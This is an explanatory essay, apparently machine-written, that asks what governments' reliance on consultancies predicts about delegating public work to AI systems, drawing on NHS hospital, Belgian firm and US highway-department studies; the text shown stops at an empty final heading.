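# What dependence on consultancies predicts about governments delegating work to AI systems

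## What the comparison claims and how it could predict anything

A consultancy is a private firm that an organisation pays to give advice, help carry it out, or lend outside authority to a decision. Governments became heavy users of consultancies in the 1980s. *Book Review* (Radanović, 2024) reports that annual public spending on consulting in Britain rose about fortyfold, from $7.1 million in 1979 to $290 million in 1990. *Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that the industry's revenue from governments worldwide exceeded $85 billion in 2018. Critics say this reliance weakened officials' judgement, blurred responsibility for decisions and made suppliers hard to leave.

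Governments now give some of the same work to general-purpose AI systems, programs that produce text, computer code or analysis on request. They get these systems from AI suppliers, the companies that develop or sell them. Several writers expect the problems governments had with consultancies to return. Whether they are right depends on what caused those problems and whether the cause remains when an AI system does the work.

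### What governments buy

Kirkpatrick and colleagues report some consensus among researchers that consultants fill three roles: they provide expertise in the form of advice, support for implementation, and legitimacy for decisions the client wants to take. The consultants surveyed in Momani's *Management consultants and the United States’ public sector* (2013) believed that agencies hired them for knowledge the public sector did not have. Implementation means doing the work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the British government paid Deloitte over a million pounds a day for its part in the Test and Trace programme (Green, *How Consultants Mangle Government*).

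It is harder to tell from a contract whether a government is buying legitimacy. When Puerto Rico faced bankruptcy in 2016, the United States created an Oversight Board, which brought in McKinsey instead of hiring a large staff because it did not want to look like a parallel government. Radanović treats this as a state hedging the political risk of unpopular measures. As a 360info article points out, a shortage of officials does not explain why governments keep choosing the most expensive option. They seem to be paying partly for the firm's name.

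An AI system can supply expertise by producing analyses, summaries and drafts. It can also do some of the implementation, such as writing software and processing cases, though somebody still has to negotiate with a hospital's doctors and answer to a minister when a deadline slips. It is uncertain how much legitimacy it can supply. A consultancy lends a government its reputation and supposed independence. An AI system has a different kind of standing because it has no career or party, and it is not obvious how much this helps a government defend an unpopular decision.

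A *credence good* is a service whose quality the buyer finds hard to judge even after receiving it. A driver who pays a garage for a new clutch gets a working car but never learns whether the old clutch would have lasted another three years. Policy advice is often a credence good, because a government that follows it does not see what would have happened otherwise.

*Hollowing out* is the claim that buying work from outside shrinks or weakens the staff who used to do it. If a restaurant buys in its desserts and lets its pastry cook go, a few years later there may be nobody in the kitchen who can make a dessert or tell whether the supplier's have got worse. In-house capability is the ability of a government's own staff to do a task, or to specify and check it when others do it.

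*Lock-in* is a state in which leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer accepts worse terms. If a printer takes only its maker's cartridges, the owner pays more when the maker raises the price, because a new printer would cost even more. Governments that escape one dependence can acquire another. In 2011, Britain set out to break up its largest IT contracts. An interviewee in Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025) says the policy ended the old suppliers' hold but left government dependent on cloud companies and without the internal capability that the new model required.

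### Three statements of the argument

*The Big Con* (2023), by the economist Mariana Mazzucato and her doctoral student Rosie Collington, supplied the premise of the comparison. It describes a confidence trick that large consultancies perform "as advisors, legitimators and outsourcers" to governments already short of capacity. The main mechanism is learning by doing. Officials who run a programme learn what goes wrong and how to fix it. If a firm runs the programme, its employees learn this instead, and the government comes to the next programme less able than before and more inclined to hire a firm. Mazzucato described the loop to Green as a self-fulfilling prophecy: "the less you do, the less you learn". Hennen (2023) compares it to muscles shrinking when a person stops exercising.

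The book's argument is narrower than its title suggests. "We’re not against consultants," Mazzucato says in The Irish Times' *Mariana Mazzucato* (2023), and in the interview with Green she distinguishes peripheral help, such as advice on organising government catering, from work central to a government's purpose. Not everyone accepts that outside advice must weaken the government that buys it. ANZSOG's *Rethinking the commissioning of consultants to enhance government policy capacity* (2021) presents research by Catherine Althaus and colleagues on how governments might use consultants while improving their own policy capacity.

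Some of Mazzucato and Collington's evidence is weaker than the mechanism. In Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, they cite the French vaccination drive, in which consultancies were deeply involved and which had given some 5,000 doses by early January 2021, compared with 316,000 in Germany and 139,000 in Spain. These counts from the opening weeks show a poor start, but they don't show that French officials had lost a skill or how much of the delay was due to the consultants.

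A Finnish study comes closer to the mechanism. *Consultocracy and its discontents* (Ylönen and Kuusela, 2019) draws on contracts, accounts and 52 interviews with officials, consultants, politicians and others. One consultant, who had worked for the Ministry of Finance for years, said that on several occasions he knew the ministry better than its section managers did. A director at the ministry agreed. The director eventually ended the arrangement, having learned the work well enough that the consultant no longer knew anything the director did not. Ylönen and Kuusela were looking for problems and do not claim that their cases are representative, but this case at least shows that knowledge had moved to a consultant and that the ministry could regain it.

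Ted Chiang's 2023 *New Yorker* essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" likens AI to the consultancy because both let managers escape blame for a harsh measure by attributing it to the adviser that recommended it. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Chiang argues that even a perfectly obedient system "could easily still cause as much harm as McKinsey has", because the harm lies in what clients ask for. He adds that a system that offered only benign solutions would lose customers to one without that limit, just as a benign consultancy would.

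Chiang has companies in mind, and the point about lost customers applies only to a buyer who wants to raise shareholder value, which a ministry does not. The point about blame applies better to governments. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that public managers, too, sometimes use consultants as scapegoats for controversial decisions.

The third statement is about government from the start. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform in the United States, wrote *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (2026) after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which supplies the AI system Claude. They call AI a second wave of outsourcing. The first wave replaced public workers with private ones, while the second "effectively replaces both with privately developed systems".

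They see three risks in it. First, an AI system can run a whole process from end to end after a single instruction. Second, agencies buy AI as general "intelligence" rather than for a defined job, so the purchase doesn't specify where delegation should stop, and automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it) makes each further step hard to resist. Third, if a system's configuration determines what an agency does, the agency makes policy through procurement, without the public notice and comment that American law requires for rulemaking. All three concerns rest on the view that career officials are a safeguard because they can recognise an unlawful order and report it.

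However, "replaces" is a forecast. Goodwin and Salem show that products containing Claude have spread through federal agencies, but this does not show that any official or contractor has been replaced.

It is difficult to establish how far AI has spread through government, and sources from 2026 document its use in office work much better than its use in decisions. The Canadian government's AI register includes only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds that many entries describe internal tools, such as a legal research platform and assistants for drafting, coding and summarising. In Britain, the introduction of Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, is "already well advanced", according to Computer Weekly's opinion article *How to make AI work for Britain*. In the United States, Goodwin and Salem report that the data company Palantir has built Anthropic's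 technology into platforms used in connection with operations involving Iran. This puts AI close to grave decisions but does not show that it makes them. Governments also still hire consultancies. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office gave a £1.7 million contract for work on civil service reform to Guidehouse Europe, which Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office signs up ‘AI-led’ professional services firm* (2026) calls "AI-led", so here the government is buying the consultancy and the AI together.

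### When a lesson carries over

A resemblance between consultancies and AI predicts nothing by itself. Private companies supply advice through both, but they also do so through textbooks. A lesson from consultancies applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it also operates with AI. A shared outcome is not enough either, because different causes can produce the same problem, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

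Mazzucato told Green that when she joined a panel on Italy's recovery from Covid-19, she found 13 people from McKinsey in the room, working for free and taking notes. She calls this practice lowballing. In her account, the firm hears how a government means to spend its money, becomes familiar, and later wins the contracts. An AI supplier might similarly offer a ministry its system free for a year, and in both cases spending may well rise afterwards. But if the ministry receives only log-ins, and nobody from the supplier hears its discussions, the mechanism Mazzucato describes is missing. Spending might still rise for another reason, such as officials having arranged their files and routines around the tool. The Italian episode is no evidence of how strong that effect would be, and a rule barring unpaid advisers from later contracts, though sensible for McKinsey, would not prevent it. The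 lesson would apply if the supplier also sent engineers to sit in the ministry's meetings.

A lesson must also be true of consultancies before it can apply to anything else, and some lessons may not be. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, for example, found no sign that consultants replaced managers in English hospitals.

The critics' case yields four candidates for effects that might carry over to AI. The first is **atrophied judgement**, caused by lack of practice. Economists and psychologists use the term deskilling for when people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because someone or something else does the work. For this to carry over, officials who use AI would have to give up the part of the work that forms judgement, not just the typing.

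**Opaque accountability** has two sources in the Finnish study. First, the official who hired the consultant can blame the consultant for a bad result, while the consultant risks only a reputation, and often not even that, since most contracts are never discussed publicly. Second, Ylönen and Kuusela found that agencies routinely classify documents about outsourcing to protect commercial secrets, even though Finnish law makes documents produced by public bodies public by default. Some lawyers expect AI to have the opposite effect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) sets out a case that AI could make government both more capable and easier to scrutinise, with a "Model and System Dossier" for each system that auditors could examine.

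The case for **lock-in** rests on what the supplier accumulates and on the buyer's wish to avoid trouble. Between 2004 and 2010, the Finnish Ministry of Finance's yearly purchases from one pay consultancy grew from €750 to €219,174. In one of those years, the ministry paid consultants €140,000 without a tender by signing several contracts that were each below the €30,000 threshold. One interviewee told Ylönen and Kuusela that it was extremely tempting to price a contract just under the threshold, because a tender might take two months of work. With AI, one would have to ask what accumulates, where it is kept, and whether the ministry can take it elsewhere.

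The last candidate is **advice that is hard to audit**. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives complains that consultancies' advice usually depends on a guarded formula. Its example is the "risk assessments" that set how much governments pay private partners to bear cost overruns on public projects. Some that government auditors exposed turned out to rest on sessions in which bidders imagined what might go wrong. The buyer's lack of expertise is an obstacle as well as the secrecy, since an official who could read the formula might still be unable to judge it.

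These candidate mechanisms correspond fairly closely to conditions that policy experts have proposed for outsourcing in general. Future Governance Forum's *The cycle of dependency* lists four conditions: a competitive market of suppliers, measurable success, a service that is not integral to the purpose of government, and a supplier that can carry most of the risk of its own failure. Lock-in follows when the market is not competitive, and unauditable advice follows when nobody can measure success. This suggests that the mechanisms are not unique to consultancies, which is some reason to look for them in AI.

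People who doubt the comparison can point to four differences. The most visible is *cost*. An AI system answers a question for a tiny fraction of a consultant's fee, which removes one complaint against consultancies and perhaps also the moment when a budget holder asks whether the advice is needed. The second is *scale*. One system can serve thousands of offices at once, and because they all rely on the same source, it can repeat a mistake in all of them. This is called correlated error.

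With AI systems, there is said to be *no revolving door*, meaning no movement of staff between government and the firms that sell to it or that it regulates. Software does not take a job in the ministry it advised, although the people who sell the software could. There is also said to be *no human counterpart*, meaning no person or firm on the supplier's side whom the government can question, sue, dismiss or make to repay. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), developers might expect that nobody will go to prison for a system's decisions, and authorities might struggle to fine the organisations involved, which would weaken the incentives that now make people careful. However, a system always has a supplier, and what a government can demand of that supplier depends on the contract and the law.

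## Consultants in English hospitals and the habit of hiring them

Critics sometimes describe governments as addicted to consultants. Researchers can test this claim in English hospitals because each hospital trust (the public body that runs one or more National Health Service (NHS) hospitals) reports its consultancy spending in its annual accounts. Across the NHS, this spending rose from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014.

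*The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) followed between 120 and 128 acute hospital trusts, about three-quarters of those in England, from 2009/10 to 2012/13. It looked for *demand inflation*, in which past spending on consultants leads to more spending on them, whatever the results. Trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year on consultants, but the median was £844,000, and a quarter of the yearly figures were below £410,000.

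### Why a hospital might buy again

Sturdy and colleagues favour an explanation from Ernst and Kieser's 2002 model. In this model, managers hire consultants to feel in control of an uncertain situation, but the feeling does not last.

Suppose a finance director is worried about a deficit, and a consultancy reassures her with a ready-made plan. After the team leaves, questions come up that the plan doesn't answer, and she hears that a neighbouring hospital has adopted something newer. Because consultancy is a credence good, she can't tell how much the first project achieved. She therefore has no particular reason to think a second would be wasted, and she buys one.

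Consultants encourage this. They are under commercial pressure to "sell on", or use one project to win the next, and they are well placed to notice what worries the client. Sturdy and colleagues cite research that puts repeat business at 50% to 70% of consultancies' projects. Managers may also hire a famous firm to look competent or to win an internal argument, and those needs recur too.

The hospital accounts contain no measure of anxiety and don't show which firms a trust hired. Sturdy and colleagues could test whether a trust that spent more on consultants in one year also spent more in the next, and they found that it did, after allowing for its size, type, location and several other characteristics. The coefficient on the previous year's spending was between 0.52 and 0.59, depending on which other variables the regression included, and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

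### Persistence or inflation?

The meaning of that coefficient depends on its units. The paper mentions rescaling its main variables, but the other coefficients in the regression make sense only if the outcome is in thousands of pounds, and 0.59 is plausible only if the previous year's spending is too. If so, the regression predicts that a trust spending £100,000 more than an otherwise similar trust this year will spend about £59,000 more next year, £35,000 more the year after and £20,000 more the year after that.

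This coefficient indicates persistence, because an extra purchase would set off ever-larger purchases only if the coefficient were above 1. It also doesn't explain why spending rose so fast across the whole NHS. The average trust's spending almost trebled between 2008/09 and 2013/14, according to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, but the regression has a separate term for each year, which absorbs any growth that all the trusts shared.

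The effect could still be expensive even though it shrinks over time. If each purchase causes the next, the extra £100,000 leads to between £109,000 and £143,000 of further spending over the following years, so the hospital spends more than twice the original amount in total. That would be demand inflation, at least in the sense that past spending leads to more spending.

But the same coefficient could appear even if no purchase ever caused another. Suppose one hospital's board likes outside advice and always spends about £2 million, while another's dislikes it and always spends about £300,000. Last year's spending would predict this year's almost perfectly, but cancelling one of the first hospital's contracts would change nothing in later years, because the board would still like outside advice. The study controls for differences such as size and teaching status, but it does not include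 a separate term for each hospital, which would absorb lasting differences like this one. The omission is understandable, because adding such terms with only four years of data causes other statistical problems. Sturdy and colleagues say that their results are not absolute proof of causality.

Some evidence also suggests that the habit can weaken. *A consultancy habit?*, a University of Bristol briefing by members of the same team, puts consultancy spending by NHS providers and commissioners at over £300 million in 2018–19. If this covers the same kinds of spending as the £640 million in 2014, the total fell by about half in five years, which suggests the dependence was fairly mild.

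### What the hospitals got for the money

Hospitals' continued use of consultants would be no cause for complaint if it saved money, as the industry claims it does. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi quote the Management Consultancies Association, the British trade body, as claiming that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend (*Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS*).

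Sturdy and colleagues used two measures of efficiency. Operational efficiency comes from an NHS index that compares each trust's costs with the sector average. Adjusted cost efficiency is the trust's total spending divided by its number of beds. Moving from low to high consultancy spending was associated with 3.54% worse operational efficiency and 8% worse adjusted cost efficiency.

The paper does not define "low" and "high". If they mean one standard deviation below and above the average, or roughly £109,000 and £2.3 million a year, the main coefficients imply losses of about 1.8% and 6.9%. The larger published figures may be based on a wider gap in spending, or they may come from the later regressions, which cover consultancy and outsourcing together.

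Even 6.9% is hard to believe as an effect of consultants. A trust of average size and cost spent about £287 million a year, so £2.2 million of extra consultancy would have to cause a loss of nearly £20 million, or about £9 for each pound of fees. Consultants may give bad advice, but a hospital that is reorganising, merging or planning a new building is likely to have both high costs and many consultants, which could account for much of the association.

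Sturdy and colleagues checked the most obvious alternative explanation, that inefficient hospitals hire consultants to fix their problems. Past inefficiency was not a statistically significant predictor of consultancy spending, and using the previous year's consultancy spending instead of the current year's gave similar results. These checks count against the idea that inefficiency simply comes first, but they don't rule out a third factor, such as a long reorganisation, that raises both costs and consultancy use for several years.

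The team's earlier study, published in 2019, makes the size of the loss even less certain. It covered the same four years and found a loss of only £10,600 per trust per year, on top of the fees. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi say that these losses "were not great" and that some trusts became more efficient. So the English evidence gives little support to the claim of £6 back for every £1, but it doesn't show whether consultants did serious damage or simply cost £1.2 million a year for little gain. The evidence also doesn't cover quality of care, so a hospital that spent more and treated its patients better would look inefficient on both measures.

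Some of the efficiency loss may arise from outsourcing. Each extra £1 million of consultancy spending was associated with a trust outsourcing about 1.3 percentage points more of its non-clinical services, such as cleaning. The efficiency loss was larger where high consultancy spending coincided with heavy outsourcing and with variable payments on private finance contracts, under which private investors fund a hospital building and the trust repays them over time. This is surprising, because advice on outsourcing is fairly standard, and a firm that has given it many times should be able to do so cheaply. Sturdy and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring adds the cost of negotiating contracts, makes clients too tolerant of familiar suppliers and diverts money from other work. They can't separate these explanations with their data.

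### Whether consultants replaced managers

Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for hollowing out in about 125 hospital trusts a year from 2008/09 to 2013/14. They combined the trusts' accounts with workforce statistics and a commercial database that listed some 30,000 NHS managers by job.

They expected no hollowing out, because managers usually hire the consultants in a hospital trust. Consultants can add expertise, strengthen managers' position against senior doctors and take the blame for unpopular decisions, but managers have no such reason to hire someone who will make management posts unnecessary.

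The managers who already do similar work are the most likely to object, because outside consultants compete with them. These managers plan projects, train others or redesign how they work. Kirkpatrick and colleagues call them the "technostructure", after the management theorist Henry Mintzberg, and they made up about 16% of managers.

The results fit this account. Trusts with more managers relative to their total staff spent more on consultants, although this result is significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5%. Trusts where a larger share of managers did internal consulting spent less, and this result is stronger. According to the University of Bristol briefing, the heaviest users of consultants were not the poorest performers, so neither a shortage of managers nor poor performance seems to explain the habit.

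The paper's description of the size of these effects does not match its published figures. It says that nine more managers in an average hospital, a 10% increase, would raise consultancy spending by about 3.4%, or £51,600. But the published coefficient is 34.4, and the outcome is the natural logarithm of spending. A 10% increase raises managers' share of the workforce from 2.2% to 2.42%, so log spending rises by 0.0022 × 34.4, or 0.076, which is a rise in spending of about 7.9%. The paper's 3.4% corresponds to about four extra managers.

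The discrepancy is bigger for internal consultants. According to the paper, one more of them for every ten managers would cut spending by about 4.3%, but the coefficient of −4.23 implies a cut of about 34%. The 4.3% figure matches an increase of one percentage point in their share of managers, which is roughly one person in a hospital with around 91 managers. These corrections make both effects larger, but neither figure is precise. In a second version of the analysis, which jointly estimates how managers and consultancy use affect each other, the coefficient on all managers is almost five times as large.

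The second version also tested for hollowing out and found no statistically significant effect of consultancy spending on the number of managers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that consultancy "does not lead to a 'hollowing out' of in-house management functions".

That claim is stronger than the estimate supports. The coefficient is −0.009, with a standard error of 0.015. For a hospital with 91 managers that increases its consultancy spending by 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 fewer managers to about 8 more. Losing 15 of 91 managers would severely hollow out the hospital's management. The study found no evidence of such a loss, but it could have missed one.

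Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method has a further problem. They used instrumental variables to separate cause from coincidence. An instrument here must change the number of managers and affect consultancy spending in no other way. One of their three instruments was the previous year's consultancy spending, but the 2022 paper, by largely the same team, argues that last year's spending affects this year's through habit. That effect would make the instrument invalid, but without it there is no demand inflation, so it is difficult to accept both papers in full. The instruments passed a standard statistical check, but that check compares them only with one another and can't rule out a fault they share.

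Finally, the study counts managers but does not measure their skill. A consultant in the Finnish finance ministry came to know the ministry better than its section managers did, but the managers still had their jobs, so a head count would have shown no change. The loss of skill may be easier to see where a buyer without experts pays more for the same work, as American highway departments may do.

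### Evidence that consultants help

The best evidence in favour of consultants comes from private companies. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023, which show how much each company paid every domestic supplier each year. They found 296 companies whose spending on ten large strategy consultancies jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They compared each group of clients with a weighted mix of companies that never hired these consultancies and whose earlier results had followed the same path.

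Over the five years from the start of the project, value added per worker (roughly, the value of what a company produces minus what it buys in, divided by its workforce) was 3.6% higher than in the comparison group. The standard error was 1.8 percentage points, so the gain is only just distinguishable from zero. Average wages rose by about 2.7%, and workers' share of value added did not fall, which counts against the view that consultants mainly move money from workers to managers and owners. Profitability and total factor productivity (output relative to all of a company's inputs, not only its labour) changed little. Managers' share of the workforce rose slightly, if it changed at all, which gives some support to the English finding that consultants do not displace managers.

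The Belgian clients did not become dependent on consultants either. Most used them for a particular project and then stopped. Fewer than 40% were still buying from these consultancies in the year after the project began, and about 20% were a year later.

It would be a mistake to apply this directly to governments, because Bijnens and colleagues excluded government bodies and companies mainly owned by government. They also mention that their focus on sudden jumps leaves out a few organisations that buy consultancy continually, which are extremely large and often "quasi-public". These continual buyers seem to be the ones most like a ministry or an NHS trust. Possibly a company stops buying because it can see from its sales whether anything improved, while a public body has no equivalent signal, but the study doesn't test this.

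Companies also choose when to hire consultants, and a company that is about to change course may do better or worse for that reason alone. Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of selection probably affects their estimates. A randomised trial avoids the problem. In 2008, the labour ministry of the Mexican state of Puebla decided to offer small companies heavily subsidised consulting, and researchers assigned consultants to 80 companies at random, according to Kellogg Insight's *What a difference a year with a consultant makes*. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary, the trial covered 432 small and medium-sized companies. Those that received consulting had higher productivity and returns on their assets after a year, and employed more people several years later. Bijnens and colleagues also cite a trial in Indian factories in which consulting raised productivity by 17%.

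These trials show that consultants can help. The gains were much larger than in Belgium, perhaps because the companies had more basic management problems to fix. When a consultant teaches a small manufacturer to keep proper accounts, the owner retains the skill, so the company is strengthened rather than hollowed out. A large public hospital already has its own finance department, so it may not benefit in the same way.

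American hospitals are a closer comparison. Non-profit hospitals there spent more than $7.8 billion on management consultancies between 2009 and 2023. *Changes in Nonprofit Hospitals’ Finances, Operations, and Quality of Care* (Bruch, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 306 that hired a consultancy for the first time between 2010 and 2022 with 513 similar hospitals that did not. On average, the first-time clients showed no significant change, compared with the others, in revenue, operating margin, staff numbers or deaths among patients with heart attacks, pneumonia or strokes. The exceptions were a slight fall in average pay and a small rise in readmissions after strokes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *For nonprofit hospitals, pricey management consultants haven't yielded better performances*. Bruch told UChicago Medicine that consultants may bring neither the large savings they advertise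 nor the damage their critics expect.

This study has the same selection problem as the others, as an editorial published alongside it pointed out. It also misses smaller contracts, because the hospitals' tax filings list only their five largest outside contracts above $100,000. Still, its result fits the £10,600 loss in the first English study better than the 8% in the second.

Bruch and colleagues suggest that they may have found so little because consultants mostly approve what the hospital was going to do anyway. This fits a survey by Bijnens and colleagues, in which 64% of the 70 academics and 52% of the 37 current or former consultants agreed that consultants mainly help managers carry out difficult decisions by lending them legitimacy. If hospitals are buying legitimacy, there is no reason to expect better results for patients or budgets, and hospitals may keep hiring consultants because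 they are getting what they wanted.

### What this predicts for AI

The first prediction is that government bodies will keep using AI systems whether or not anyone has shown that they help. Hospitals in England went on buying consultancy without evidence that it saved money. The mechanism that Ernst and Kieser describe could work at least as well with AI. An official who is unsure about a draft can ask the system, feel more confident, and ask again when the next doubt arises. That cycle takes minutes and needs no approval if the department has already paid for the system, whereas with a consultancy it takes months and requires a contract each time. Most of the Belgian companies stopped buying consultancy when a project ended, and an AI licence has no equivalent natural end.

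Part of the mechanism is weaker for AI systems, though. A consultant working on site notices what the client is worried about and proposes another project. An AI system does not ordinarily do this, although the supplier's sales staff might. Clients seeking legitimacy may also keep hiring consultancies for it.

The hospital studies don't show whether purchases cause further purchases or whether some organisations just tend to use outside help more. A government could test this for AI fairly easily by giving licences to a random selection of offices for a year, withdrawing them, and then letting every office decide whether to pay for its own. If use creates demand, the offices that had licences will buy more than the others. If lasting differences between offices explain the pattern, both groups will buy at about the same rate. Free trials are therefore risky if use creates demand, but mostly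 harmless if it doesn't.

The second prediction is that managers will not buy AI systems that replace managers. Where they control the budget, they will tend to choose systems that help them do their work or extend their influence. This prediction is based more on managers' interests than on the English estimate, which is too imprecise to be strong evidence. It also applies only to the jobs of the people who make the decision. Nothing in the hospital studies suggests that managers would hesitate to replace clerks or junior analysts, and if they did, future managers would have fewer places to learn the work. In-house analysts might resist, as internal consultants in hospitals seem to have done, but they don't usually control the budget.

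Even for managers, reluctance to abolish their own jobs is a safeguard only when they make the decision. Kirkpatrick and colleagues limit their argument to organisations where managers choose whether to hire consultants, and they accept that consultancy could damage in-house capability where a regulator imposes it. The same could happen if ministers ordered departments to replace staff with AI, as New Zealand's plan to cut public servants envisages.

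## American highway departments with too few engineers of their own

Every American state resurfaces highways, so researchers can examine whether states with few engineers of their own pay more for it.

State departments of transportation usually hire private contractors to build and repair roads. The departments choose the projects, describe them and supervise the work, but many now hire consultancies for some of these tasks too. These consultancies are engineering firms rather than strategy firms like McKinsey, but critics raise the same worry about them.

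### How a state buys a road

*Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) describes a typical resurfacing job. The department decides what the job includes, and a staff engineer or a consultant draws up the plans and estimates the cost. The department then publishes the plans with a list of everything the job needs, such as 5 tons of asphalt binder. Each contractor names a price for every item, the department multiplies these prices by the listed quantities, and the lowest total normally wins. The department inspects the work during construction. If the plans are wrong or the department changes its mind, it negotiates a *change order* with the contractor, which amends the contract.

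A mistake in the plans can raise costs in two ways. Contractors who notice that the plans are vague bid higher to cover the risk. If nobody notices until work has begun, the department has to negotiate a price with a contractor who no longer faces competitors. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) gives examples that include $12,000 for hitting unexpected rock and $404,250 for redoing work because the material in the original plans performed badly.

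Inspection takes skill too, since the inspector has to be able to tell whether the contractor did the work it is billing for. One contractor complained to the researchers that consultants hired as inspectors just ask for the contractor's quantities and copy them down. The complaint is more believable coming from a contractor, because lax inspection makes it easier for contractors to overcharge.

### What the fifty states pay

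In 2022, Liscow and colleagues surveyed state officials and contractors about a standard job, resurfacing five miles of flat two-lane road for between $1 million and $5 million, and got replies from 123 officials and 211 contractors. According to the 2025 version of the study, 88% of the officials and 59% of the contractors said their state's department was understaffed, and 64% of the officials and 78% of the contractors said relying on consultants raised costs. Only about 13.5% of the officials and 3% of the contractors contacted replied, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. However, according to census data, state highway employment did fall by about 20% between 1997 and 2020.

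The team then collected the actual costs of 250 resurfacing projects, five from each state, that began in 2018 or 2019. The average was $368,000 per lane-mile (one mile of one lane). They compared these costs with 79 measures from the survey, allowing for the size of the job, local wages, population density and weather. Most of the measures showed no clear relationship with cost. Of those that did, even after a correction for running so many tests, reported consultant costs had the largest association. Where they were one standard deviation higher, states paid almost 20% more, or about $70,000 per lane-mile, which comes to just over $1 million for a project of average size.

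This figure covers only what the department paid the contractor and excludes consultants' fees, so consultants' high hourly rates can't explain it. Liscow and colleagues report that people in the industry most often blame consultants' lack of institutional knowledge, which leads to mistakes in the plans and slow answers to contractors' questions.

"Reported consultant costs" measures opinion, though. The survey asked how the department's use of consultants affected costs, with answers from "reduces costs a large amount" to "increases costs a large amount". Officials in an expensive state may be more inclined to blame consultants. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, summarises the result as lower costs where states use consultants less, but this survey question can't establish that.

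The staffing measure doesn't depend on opinion, but the result is less precise. States with one standard deviation more highway employees per resident have 16% lower costs on average. Liscow now expresses the same estimate as 26% lower costs for each extra employee per 1,000 residents. That figure is larger because it describes a larger increase in staff. The average state has only 0.92 highway employees per 1,000 residents, so adding one more per 1,000 would more than double its staff. The estimate is significant only at the 15% level, so chance could fairly easily have produced it.

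Liscow and colleagues also found that states where respondents expected one standard deviation more change orders paid about $60,000 more per lane-mile. They interpret frequent change orders as a sign of poor planning, because resurfacing is a simple job that should produce few surprises.

These cross-state results are all correlations. A state with badly damaged roads might have complicated jobs, many change orders, more consultants and high costs, even with excellent engineers. The 2024 analyses of consultants and staffing don't adjust for road roughness, although rougher roads cost significantly more to resurface. One reason to leave roughness out is that understaffing may be part of why the roads are rough.

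Costs are also about 8% lower with each additional bidder and 10% higher with 50 more pages in the basic contract template, according to Liscow. Thin staffing may be partly responsible for low bidder numbers and long contracts, because a department with few engineers has less time to find bidders or simplify its documents. But both could also raise costs in a well-staffed department.

### Individual engineers in California

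Evidence from California avoids some of these problems because it comes from comparing projects within one department. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, employs about 7,000 engineers. For each project, its records list a project head, who oversees the planning, design and bidding, and a construction head, who deals with the contractor once work begins.

Liscow and colleagues measured an engineer's quality by pay, adjusted for job title and year. Caltrans has a rigid pay scale, so an engineer who earns more than others with the same title probably has more experience or a better record. The measure is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the engineer after an expensive project.

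Across about 1,700 Californian projects, cost per mile was 11% lower under a project head who was one standard deviation better. Projects with a head at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14% less than those with a head at the 25th, a difference of $384,000 on the median project. Better construction heads slightly reduced cost overruns but had no detectable effect of their own on total costs. They take over after the department has settled the plans and accepted a price. Most of the savings therefore seem to come from specifying the job well, with a smaller contribution from supervising it.

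The team also found that when an extra 1% of a district's engineers retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3%, and the projects took about 12 days longer. If 1% retired across the whole state, Caltrans would save $14.4 million in salaries and benefits but pay $80.2 million more for its roads. The claim that keeping experienced engineers saves about six times what they cost comes from this comparison. It leaves out the pensions of those who leave and the cost of replacing them, both of which would add to the net cost of retirements.

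The 4.3% is surprisingly large. If losing a good project head raises costs by 11%, the retiring engineers would have had to run about 40% of a district's spending to produce an effect that size. Liscow and colleagues simulated effects of 2.8% to 6.2%, but only by assuming that the retirees would have led large projects. Extra work for the remaining engineers might account for some of the rest. The effect on the cost of the median project was only about half as large and not statistically significant, so a few expensive projects may explain much of the result. The six-to-one ratio is best treated as a rough estimate, although even half of it would justify paying experienced engineers more to stay.

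In 2014, California's Legislative Analyst's Office reported that Caltrans had too many engineers preparing and overseeing projects, and Assembly Republicans later proposed cutting 3,500 posts, according to the Center for Jobs' *Is Caltrans Wasting Millions on Idle Staff?*. A department can have too many engineers overall and still lose money when its best ones leave, so staff numbers may be an unreliable measure of in-house capability.

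### When consultants work well

The highway studies are consistent with states contracting out some work. In Statecraft's *What Is America's Infrastructure Cost Problem?*, Liscow gives the example of a subway tunnel. New York digs tunnels too rarely to employ tunnelling experts for 30 years, so it makes sense to hire a firm that digs them all the time. But the city still needs enough people to manage that firm. He says Boston at one point had five people managing its multibillion-dollar Green Line project.

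Another Boston project suggests that a consultancy's work depends heavily on its client. Massachusetts has spent 13 years planning to replace a crumbling highway overpass in the Allston neighbourhood, with the engineering consultancy VHB doing much of the design. In 2019, the state's transportation department proposed a temporary highway over the Charles River, then withdrew the proposal when the state's environmental agency objected. Miller reports in *Outsourcing the Drawing Board* that VHB also worked on nine of Boston's ten largest active developments, most of which are moving ahead. He thinks the private developers were better able to direct the firm. Miller is running for the state legislature on a promise to hire more in-house staff, and a highway needs agreement from more public bodies than a private building does. Still, VHB seems to have done better work for clients that knew what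 they wanted.

### A fault the agency could not prove

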